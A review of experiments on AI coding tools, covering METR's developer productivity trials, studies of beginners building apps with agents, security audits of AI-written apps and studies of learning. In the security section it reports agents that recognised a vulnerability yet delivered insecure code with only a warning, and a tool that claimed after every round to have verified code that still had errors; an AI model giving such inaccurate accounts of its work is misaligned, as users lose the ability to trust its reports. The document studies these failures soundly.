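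Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined trials of developers doing their normal jobs at three companies. Those with an AI autocomplete tool completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more than experienced ones. The researchers measured tasks by counting pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. METR objects that AI might lead people to split the same work into more pull requests, which would raise the count without raising productivity.

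In that result, "experience" means experience as a developer, so the larger gains for junior staff are weak evidence of how long autocomplete takes to learn. The gains fit the economic model in which a tool supplies some of the engineering knowledge its user lacks, but junior developers may also have had more routine work or accepted more of the suggestions.

Both studies tested autocomplete with models weaker than GPT-4, so the 56% and 26% figures are now mainly of historical interest and provide little evidence about learning to use agents.

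### METR's 2025 trial

METR's trial tested 16 experienced developers on real work. They regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split the larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. For each job, the developer estimated how long it would take with AI and without it. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether to allow AI. When METR allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their working time on each job, including any changes that reviewers asked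 for, and usually recorded their screens. METR paid them $150 an hour, so they had no reason to rush.

They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR estimated the effect with this equation:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took. AI is 1 if METR allowed AI on the task and 0 if it did not. F is the developer's forecast, made before the coin toss, of how long the task would take without AI. Including F adjusts for some tasks being harder than others. The constants α, β and δ are estimated from the data, and ε is the variation the equation does not explain. The proportional change in time due to AI is e^β − 1.

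Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure uses the forecasts to correct for that. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. On tasks timed from screen recordings, the slowdown was 25%, compared with 24% using the developers' reported times for the same tasks, so errors in their timekeeping do not explain the result.

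Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor's AI generated. On tasks with AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output and another 4% waiting for it. They often knew things about their project that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line was needed for compatibility with older software.

AI slowed the developers more on kinds of task they knew well, while some found it very useful on unfamiliar work. One developer, writing Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain steps in saving or sharing code) for the first time, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. This fits the larger gains for junior staff in the company trials, since AI helped less there too when people already knew more. METR says its result is consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

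One weakness is that developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they did the tasks without AI when they were fresh, working with AI would look slower than it was. No developer reported doing this, but METR could not rule it out.

### Believed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. By that estimate, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take about 80 with it, but the actual figure was about 119. Experts who had only read a description of the trial were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

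Although the developers misjudged AI's overall effect, they were better at predicting how its effect would differ between tasks. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they expected it to save less. They therefore already had some skill with the tools.

The developers may have confused ease with speed. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests that they benefited from it even if it didn't save them time.

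Self-reports have remained high since then. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The answers on speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-priority jobs quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, even though the project hardly needed it.

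Respondents with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, which could reflect either learning or a selection effect. People could also hold a mistaken belief about their speed through years of practice. The lowest estimates of added value came from METR's own staff, who knew about the gap in the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so respondents may have been unusually interested in AI.

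### The 50-hour result

Willison suggested that the 2025 developers were slow because they were still learning. METR looked for signs of this and found that AI slowed the seven of 16 developers (44%) who had used Cursor before about as much as it slowed the rest. Earlier use of Copilot or chat programs made no clear difference either.

METR then left out each developer's first AI tasks, up to the first eight, in case unfamiliarity with the tool had caused the slowdown. The estimate changed little. Eight tasks amount to roughly 16 hours of practice, so a few days' work with Cursor did not noticeably help. However, the check is weak when many tasks are left out. Leaving out eight removes seven developers entirely and keeps only 29 of the 136 AI tasks, according to METR's count of tasks per person.

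The last check grouped tasks by the developer's total hours with Cursor, including hours they reported from before the trial and hours they spent on AI tasks during it. The slowdown showed no clear trend up to 50 hours. Beyond 50 hours, tasks took about 25% less time with AI than without.

All the tasks beyond 50 hours came from one developer. After METR published the paper, a second developer said they had misreported their earlier use and had spent more than 100 hours with Cursor before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. METR explains in a footnote that moving the second developer's tasks into the top group reduces that group's apparent speedup from about 25% to about zero. The chart still shows the original figure because METR wanted to treat all the developers' answers the same way.

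The trial therefore doesn't support the claim that people need 50 hours to benefit from Cursor. METR used 50 hours only as the boundary of its top group, and the two people above it had opposite results. The one who was faster with AI may have been faster with it from the start, and used Cursor more because it suited their work. METR also mentions that heavy users may become slower at working without AI, which would increase the measured benefit even if they used AI no better than before.

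The trial also doesn't show that there is nothing to learn. Nearly all the developers had used language models before, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours. METR had also taught them the basics of Cursor in a half-hour call, and sometimes sent them tips after watching their recordings, so they may already have made the quick early gains of a complete newcomer. But hardly anyone had more than 50 hours with Cursor, while Steve Yegge talks of 2,000. If improvement begins only after a delay, as in many of the practice curves psychologists have studied, 50 hours could fall within the delay.

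The trial was also too small to detect moderate learning. With all 246 tasks, METR could only place the average effect between 2% and 39%. Comparing one half of the tasks with the other roughly doubles the uncertainty, so practised users would have had to become more than a quarter faster, relative to the others, for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Practice could have brought a 10% or 15% improvement that METR could not detect.

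The checks make it less likely that the developers were slow only because the editor was new to them. Those who used similar editors for tasks with and without AI were still 24% slower with it.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an outside reanalysis, examines how far the 19% slowdown applies to other developers and projects. Results usually vary when researchers repeat a trial elsewhere, but a single trial cannot show by how much, so the reanalysis estimates the variation from sets of past medical and economic trials. It puts the chance that AI slowed developers on average, across settings, at between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. Its plausible effects range from 55% less time to 193% more. Other developers could therefore have had large speedups in early 2025 without contradicting METR's result.

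### The second experiment

METR began a new experiment in August 2025, when developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten developers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Developers again described each task before METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned that these results were an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping developers.

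| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes a speedup on its own. The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is still somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. Better tools are an obvious explanation, but the returning developers had also had months to practise. Only ten of the original 16 returned, and AI may have suited them better or worse than the other six. The tools, the developers' experience and the makeup of the group all changed together, so the data cannot show how much each contributed.

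Comparing the returning developers with the new recruits doesn't settle whether practice helped, even though both groups used tools from the same period. Returning developers, who had extra practice from the first trial, saved 18% and recruits saved 4%, but the difference is only about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The recruits also weren't necessarily new to AI, and they worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where the first trial's findings suggest that AI should help more.

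The most serious problem was that developers increasingly refused to work without AI, and some would not join the study because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

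If developers hold back the tasks that AI would speed up most, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. If the developer submits only the six, the measured saving would be 10%, compared with 38% for all ten.

This kind of selection would also distort a learning curve. As people get better with agents, they find more tasks that seem pointless to do unaided, and withhold more of them from the trial. The most skilled users could then show no larger gains than beginners.

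Agents made it harder to measure how long a task took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than it had measured, and that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

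### Differences between developers

An average saving of a few per cent could mean that AI saves everyone a little time, or that it saves some people a lot while others lose time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to look for such differences. Across the whole sample, tasks took about 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. This resembles the first trial, in which developers were better at telling which tasks suited AI than at judging its overall effect.

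TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a model that pulls noisy individual results towards the average. The largest estimated time saving for any one developer was 25%, well above the average but far below the threefold speedup that the median survey respondent reported.

To see how much the missing tasks and people might matter, TFD assumed that half the tasks and half the people were missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the data. This raised the overall saving to 20%. The figure is a rough illustration, because nobody knows what the missing tasks would have shown and TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured AI. The one-hour cut-off was also chosen from several because it gave a large difference. TFD did not calculate the uncertainty in any of these figures.

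TFD did not compare developers by their experience with AI, so the reanalysis cannot show whether the person with the largest saving, 25%, was a more skilled user. Easier code, more suitable tasks or luck could also explain that result. Researchers would need reliable records of each person's practice to link the differences to skill with the tools, because one wrong answer can matter a lot, as the misreported Cursor hours in the first trial show.

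### Comparing models on a fixed task

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

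Participants in the pilot could not hold back tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. Random assignment should also have given the two groups similar amounts of practice on average, so the pilot, unlike the second experiment, can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of experience. On this task, an Opus 4.6 user would have had to become 1.8 times as fast through practice to match the gain from switching to Fable 5. None of the earlier trials found that experience with AI had nearly so large an effect.

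This study covered only one research task, as the web-server trial covered only one programming task, and other work may benefit much less. Its results do not show how people with either model would compare with people using no AI, or whether veterans got more from Fable 5 than newcomers did.

That month, METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how quickly the company as a whole was improving its models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. A company's research pace also depends on its computing power, staff and choice of projects, so a doubling does not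 mean that each developer finishes tasks twice as fast, or that developers became faster through practice.

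## Experiments on what beginners can build with AI

The professional developers in METR's trials could have done their tasks without AI, so the trials measured how much time it saved. Beginners often couldn't do the task at all without AI, so studies of them measure how good the result is and test whether anything they already know predicts its quality.

### People who had never programmed

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports the largest experiment to include people who had never programmed. In spring 2024, the researchers gave data-science tasks to management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), more than 60% of whom had never written code or knew only the basics. The consultants were randomly assigned to use either ChatGPT with GPT-4 or ordinary resources such as Google and Stack Overflow. After 15 to 20 minutes of training, each consultant did two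 of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The analysis covered 487 people, and 44 of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI as a benchmark.

The coding task was to write a Python program that cleaned and merged two sales files and found the top five customers. The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher than the other group. Consultants who had never coded reached 84% of the data scientists' benchmark with AI and 29% without it, according to BCG's own account.

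Those scores gave credit for each of ten steps, but a program had to get every step right to list the correct customers. Five of the 167 consultants who did the coding task with ChatGPT got a perfect score, and nobody in the other group did.

Most of the consultants already cleaned data at work with tools that need no code, so they knew what a correct result should look like. AI helped less on the other two tasks, raising scores by 20 points for checking statistical analyses and 18 for predicting football results. Among those using AI, people with moderate coding experience scored 10 to 20 points higher than novices on all three tasks, including the statistics task, which involved no coding. BCG attributes the difference to coders' habit of breaking a problem into parts that can be checked. But BCG could not assign coding experience at random, and people who had learned to code may also have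 known more mathematics.

Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it did no better than the group that had not. They had practised for three hours at most, and nobody had told them to expect a test. The ChatGPT users had also become more overconfident in the tool. For four problems that ChatGPT could not solve, they rated its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the other group did. By this measure, a few hours of use left people slightly worse at knowing what to delegate, which is part of using the tool well.

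The designers chose only tasks that GPT-4 could not do alone. A current agent could probably do at least the coding task from a single request, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Evidence from 2026 about people who have never programmed comes mostly from single cases. *Code for All* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an online contest in which entrants had a month to build a web app using only AI-written code. One entrant had no coding experience and used ChatGPT 5.0 to build a mood diary and put it online. Three judges gave it 77 points out of 100 before a bonus for early submission. It scored 16.3 out of 20 for functionality, compared with 18 for a more ambitious project, a marketplace for second-hand goods built by a pair with three and four years' experience. The mood diary closely resembled an app that the organisers had demonstrated in a workshop, so the entrant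 did not have to work out what to build.

The contest may also have had a large selection effect, since it attracted 184 teams but the judges graded only 40 projects. If beginners were more likely to give up, the graded projects overstate what a typical beginner can do.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a primary-school teacher with no programming background who built an app for managing school trips. She wrote the specification, tested the app and had its bugs corrected. She was already skilled with AI tools and had made more than 20 other things with Google's AI in an online course. She also knew from her work what the app had to do. Her success shows that someone without engineering knowledge can build a tool for their own job, but one case, reported in a paper she co-wrote, is weak evidence of how often people succeed.

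### Which skills predict a better app

The most careful study of prior skills is *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), from ETH Zurich. It tested 100 university students who had all taken an introductory computer-science course and used language models for programming, so it provides no evidence about people with no training.

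Each student explored a working sample app, described it to an AI agent, tried out what the agent built and asked for changes. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and the students never saw its code. Heise's *What makes good vibe coders?* describes the three tasks as rebuilding a meal planner, adding features to an app for organising university courses, and rebuilding an abstract app with no apparent purpose. The researchers used sample apps instead of written descriptions, which students could have pasted into the prompt. They added the abstract app because a model can fill in details that the user forgets to mention when the app is a familiar kind, such as a meal planner.

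One of the researchers graded every app without knowing who had made it, scoring each main feature on a four-point scale. The students also took a computer-science test and a reasoning test, and wrote a short essay explaining a technical idea to a non-expert. The tests and essay took 57 minutes of a 105-minute session, which left at most 48 minutes for the three apps.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.45 and the best was 0.83. Task averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.55. Several students ran out of time close to a correct solution, so the scores measure what they could do in about 15 minutes per app.

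The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the app score. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were none.

| Measure | Correlation with app score | After adjusting for reasoning ability |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-science achievement | .39 (p < .001) | .28 (p = .005) |
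| Reasoning ability | .35 (p < .001) | |
| Writing | .29 (p = .003) | .19 (p = .066) |
| Frequency of using language models | −.26 (p = .010) | |

The correlation of .39 between computer-science achievement and app scores is moderate. A student who did better than about 84% of the others on the computer-science test would score about 0.52 on the apps on average, compared with 0.45 for all students. Computer-science achievement and writing together accounted for 21% of the variation in app scores. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, since the scores came from three short tasks and one grader.

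After the adjustment for reasoning ability, the correlation with computer-science achievement is still clear, but the one with writing is not. The two adjusted figures differ by less than 0.1, which could easily be chance with only 100 students, so they don't establish that computer science matters more. Writing skill could also plausibly help through better prompts, since students who wrote better essays tended to write clearer prompts, and students with clearer prompts tended to build better apps (r = .48).

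Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that studying computer science helps even people who can't see the code, because it teaches them to break a problem into parts and to describe precisely what a program should do. They expect this knowledge to matter more when people can also read and edit the code. But students chose how much computer science to study, so those who studied more may have differed in other ways.

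Programming experience also predicted success in an experiment where people could see the code. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) gave participants two security-related programming tasks, with or without GitHub Copilot. Everyone completed the easier task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. On the harder task, 10 of the 22 people without Copilot produced working code. Copilot made success much more likely, but people with more programming experience still did better after the analysis adjusted for Copilot use. How often people normally used Copilot had no clear effect.

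### Why frequent users did worse

In the ETH study, frequent users of language models built worse apps than less frequent users. Everyday use therefore does not seem to have given these students much skill at directing a coding agent, though the result doesn't show that using AI had made them worse.

The students rated how often they used language models in general, on a five-point scale, so the study did not measure practice at vibe coding. A student who asked ChatGPT to rewrite emails every day would count as a frequent user even if they had never built an app with it.

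Frequent users also wrote worse essays (r = −.28). Weak writers may turn to AI for help, or relying on AI may make people write worse. The published correlations imply that adjusting for essay scores would shrink the correlation between AI use and app-building from −.26 to about −.19, so writing may explain part of that link. Computer-science achievement can't explain it, because frequent users scored no better or worse on the computer-science test.

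Thorgeirsson and colleagues had not planned this analysis. They ran it to find out why computer-science achievement predicted success, thinking that the stronger students might simply have used AI more. Unplanned analyses are more likely to produce chance results, so this one needs repeating. The students had also volunteered for a paid experiment, and the frequent AI users among them may not be typical of frequent users elsewhere. Only students who had already used AI for programming could take part, so the study can't compare them with non-users.

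### How beginners give instructions and test

*Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) used recordings to compare how nine students from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced software-engineering course worked with AI. Each student had 60 minutes to build a personal budgeting app on Replit, a website where users describe an app and AI builds it. The researchers labelled everything the students did but did not grade the apps.

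On average, 28.9% of an introductory student's prompts gave the AI almost no useful information, compared with 8.4% of an advanced student's. Such a prompt might say only that something still wasn't working. Seven of the ten advanced students, but only one of the nine introductory students, wrote prompts that referred to a particular piece of code. In one such prompt, a student asked whether line 118 of one file was passing on the right data. Current agents can often run the app and read the error messages themselves, so a vague bug report is probably less of a problem now than it was in 2025.

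Within an hour, four of the 19 students had abandoned their first attempt and started again, three of them to make the job simpler for the AI. Willison gives similar advice for conversations that go in circles.

Both groups tested their apps in much the same way. They interacted with the running app 1,164 times, but tried something unusual, such as a negative amount or an empty field, in only 26 of those interactions. Nobody wrote an automated test. Many students were still fixing basic functions when time ran out, which may explain why they rarely tested unusual cases.

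In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), people making maps with AI also judged their programs mainly by looking at the output, which was not always enough to tell whether a program was correct. Participants in *AppLooper* (2026), who rated their programming experience 1.5 out of 5 on average, built apps from their own ideas and then rated the quality themselves. Such ratings show whether owners are satisfied, but they have the same weakness, because they don't reflect faults the owner has not noticed.

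Beginners seem to know that such faults exist. In a survey described in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers, novices and experienced developers all agreed that AI-generated code can look correct but behave incorrectly.

The scores in these studies come from models dating from 2025 or earlier:

| Study | People | AI used | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | Consultants who had never coded | GPT-4 | 90 minutes | 84% of the data scientists' benchmark on the coding task |
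| Geng and colleagues | 19 programming students | Replit's agent and assistant | 60 minutes | No grades |
| Thorgeirsson and colleagues | 100 students who had taken an introductory course | Claude Sonnet 4 | At most 48 minutes for three apps | Average score of 0.45 out of 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | One person who had never programmed | ChatGPT 5.0 | One month | 77 out of 100 |

Current agents would probably raise all of these scores. If AI substitutes for engineering knowledge, these agents should also weaken the link between computer-science achievement and app quality. Researchers could check this by repeating the ETH study with a newer model and harder apps.

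### Security faults

Some of the most serious faults don't show up in normal use. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 public web apps built with Claude Code or Lovable, a website similar to Replit. AI had written at least 90% of the code in each app. AI auditors searched for vulnerabilities, and two of the researchers then checked that each one was exploitable.

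The study found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the apps, and rated about two-thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities as high or critical severity. It did not record whether the builders could program, so 91% can't be taken as the rate for beginners. It also did not audit similar apps written by people, so it can't show whether AI did worse than people would have.

In one app, the sign-in page looked up the user's email address and let them in without checking the password. The code included a comment to add the check later. An owner who signed in normally would think the page worked, and would discover the problem only by trying a wrong password. The students on Replit rarely tried that sort of test.

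More than half of the vulnerabilities arose because the code broke a security rule that the user had not mentioned, such as the rule that the server must check who is allowed to see a record. A beginner who has never heard of the rule won't think to ask for it or test whether the code follows it.

Some ways to prevent vulnerabilities are easy to learn, however. Deng and colleagues recreated 70 of the situations in which an agent had introduced a vulnerability and gave an agent each task three times under each of eight conditions. None of the prompts mentioned the relevant security rule.

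| Condition | Runs in which the vulnerability returned |
|---|---|
| Short, non-expert prompt with GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model | 25.7% |
| Same prompt, weaker model (Luna) | 39.5% |
| Same prompt, stronger model (Sol) | 26.2% |
| Asked for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Added ready-made security instructions to the agent | 11.9% |
| Asked for an app ready for production | 11.0% |
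| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking for an app that was ready for production more than halved the vulnerability rate, while switching from the mid-range model to the strongest one made no real difference. A beginner can learn to ask for this in a minute. The remaining risk is still considerable, because an app has many places where something can go wrong. If an app had six such places and each failed independently 11% of the time, about half of such apps would have at least one vulnerability.

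The detailed technical prompt did worst, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less judgment of its own. The researchers had deliberately left the security rule out of that prompt, and an engineer who knew the rule might well have included it, so the result doesn't mean that engineers would get less secure apps than beginners. It is more of a warning to beginners who copy technical instructions they don't understand.

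Beginners also can't rely on an agent's report that its work is sound. In about a fifth of the runs where the vulnerability returned, the agent had identified the risk and still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes an app built with Gemini 3.8 Flash that contained design and coding errors, although the tool stated after every round that it had verified its code. The paper reports that repeated testing and correction eventually produced a satisfactory app, and argues that non-developers can follow the same procedure.

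Experienced programmers can get much more reliable software from agents. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), an experienced programmer directed agents to write software, which the researchers then tested with random input. The only crashes they saw in the AI-written software came from older libraries it relied on. The programmer's procedure included an audit for security and correctness, which often took longer than any other stage. A beginner may not know to ask for such an audit, but the makers of coding agents could build one in.

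### Changing the software later

The experiments with beginners lasted from an hour to a month, so they ended before most of the apps would have needed major changes. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compared how well an agent could build on another agent's code and on a person's code. It found that agent-written code was harder to build on, and that the problems accumulated as later work built on it. Standard measures of code quality generally did not explain the difference, so a beginner could not rely on an automatic quality score to spot the problem early.

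The test did not involve beginners, and a better model may be able to clean up code an earlier one wrote. But the owner would still have to judge whether the new version did everything the old one did, which is harder for someone who does not understand the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that even computer-science students understood their projects less well when agents helped build them.

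## Experiments on whether beginners learn programming while using AI

A working app built with an agent doesn't show how much programming a beginner learned, because the agent could have produced it even if the beginner learned almost nothing. To measure learning, researchers take away or restrict the AI, then ask people to explain code, find bugs or write more code themselves.

### Learning a new library with a chat assistant

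Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio. Trio is a library of ready-made code for asynchronous programming, in which a program continues with other jobs while it waits for one to finish. Anthropic describes the developers as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so they were beginners only at Trio.

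Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One displayed a running count of seconds while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled any that were missing. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the complete answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used. They had to find bugs, work out what code did and explain concepts. They did not have to write code, because Shen and Tamkin did not want people to lose marks for forgetting syntax.

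Developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance, so spending less time on the work doesn't fully explain their lower scores. Some developers in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

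The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The median developer without AI ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for the median AI user. Some of these errors were specific to Trio, such as forgetting to wait for an asynchronous function to finish, and the quiz covered the same ideas. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing such errors unaided taught people how the library works. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it because they did not vary the number of errors.

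Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
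| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as developers without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. Handing over the debugging saved the slowest users neither time nor effort, and they also learned the least. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

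These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming could ask better questions and would also do better on the quiz. The trial shows that access to the assistant lowered scores on average, but it doesn't prove that the people who delegated everything would have scored higher if they had asked for explanations.

### Building a game with an agent

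*(Im)Paired Programming* studied 54 computer-science students who had been coding for more than five years on average. They had 50 minutes to build a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. The researchers randomly assigned some students an agent that edited their files directly, and others a chatbot that could not see their code and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time. The chatbot users therefore had to write most of the game themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

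Agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own program without being able to see it, except for short extracts in some questions.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
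| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Across all four kinds of question, agent users averaged about 67% and chatbot users 84%. When agent users had to recognise their own code, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. That may not matter much, since a programmer can normally reread a file. Their trouble with the third kind of question is more serious, because they often misjudged the purpose of code that was in front of them. On the last kind, which asked how the website would behave, the two groups did equally well. These questions may have been too easy, according to the paper, but both groups got about a quarter of them wrong. Agent users may have understood what their game did almost as well as chatbot users, but known much less about how the code did it.

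The students then had 20 minutes to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Few had expected a second task, and everyone could use only the restricted chatbot. The former agent users scored about 4 points higher on a 100-point scale, but the confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so a sizeable advantage for either group remains possible. A statistical breakdown in the paper suggests that two effects cancelled out. Agent users would have gained about 18 points from starting with a better program and lost about 20 from understanding it less.

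Agent users who engaged more with the code tended to understand it better. The seven who at some point accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. But the first group had also known more about web programming beforehand, and they still scored lower on average than the chatbot users.

Students could tell how well they understood their code, as those who reported weaker understanding generally scored lower. Developers in METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, misjudged how much AI affected their speed. Students who used the agent still preferred it, and one of them said, "I didn't have to think at all."

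### How equal output can hide unequal skill

Before the game task, the students took a short quiz on the languages used to build web pages. In both groups, those who did better on the quiz later understood their own programs better. In the chatbot group they also built more accurate games, but with the agent, students who knew little handed in games about as good as those of students who knew a lot.

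A teacher or employer who saw only the agent users' games would therefore have judged the strong and weak students equally skilled. But their understanding still differed, which could matter when the agent makes a mistake it can't find or a colleague asks why the program works as it does.

Agents probably even out differences in people's output only on tasks the agents can almost complete alone. In the ETH Zurich study, where the apps were harder to get right, students who knew more computer science built better ones. Agents will be able to complete more kinds of task as they improve, so it will be harder to judge a person's ability from the work they submit.

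If researchers measure only output, the learning curve of a beginner using a good agent may seem to plateau on the first afternoon. The beginner's engineering knowledge could still be close to its starting level, which researchers would see only by testing that knowledge separately.

### First-year students and the time they saved

Most people in those two experiments could already program. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) instead tested 55 undergraduates who were taking or had recently finished their first computer-science course. The students had 30 minutes to complete three short functions in C, using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI features switched off.

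The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs, and the others scored 69%. On ten open questions about the work, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, the scores on the same questions were 39% and 52%. The gap was nearly unchanged, so it probably arose while they were working rather than because the ChatGPT group forgot faster. After two days, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 others.

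ChatGPT users also spent about 16 minutes on the problems, compared with 24 for the search group. Some of the gap may therefore come from practising less, and might shrink if students used the eight minutes they saved for another exercise. Bergh and Vassar did not test this.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave students with and without AI the same amount of time, although the experiment was not about programming. The 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for those who used AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write the essay, but students again chose how to use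 it.

This result makes it unlikely that AI always reduces what people learn in a given time. But it may not carry over to programming, because the students were learning facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain well, while a programmer also has to practise finding out why code doesn't work. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, where both groups spent similar amounts of time, the AI users learned less.

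### Young beginners who did no worse

An older experiment found no harm from AI among complete beginners. Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, taught Python to 69 children and teenagers aged 10 to 17 who had never written code as text. About half could use Codex, an early OpenAI model (the company later reused the name for its coding agent). These learners typed a description of the code they wanted, and the model inserted the code into their program.

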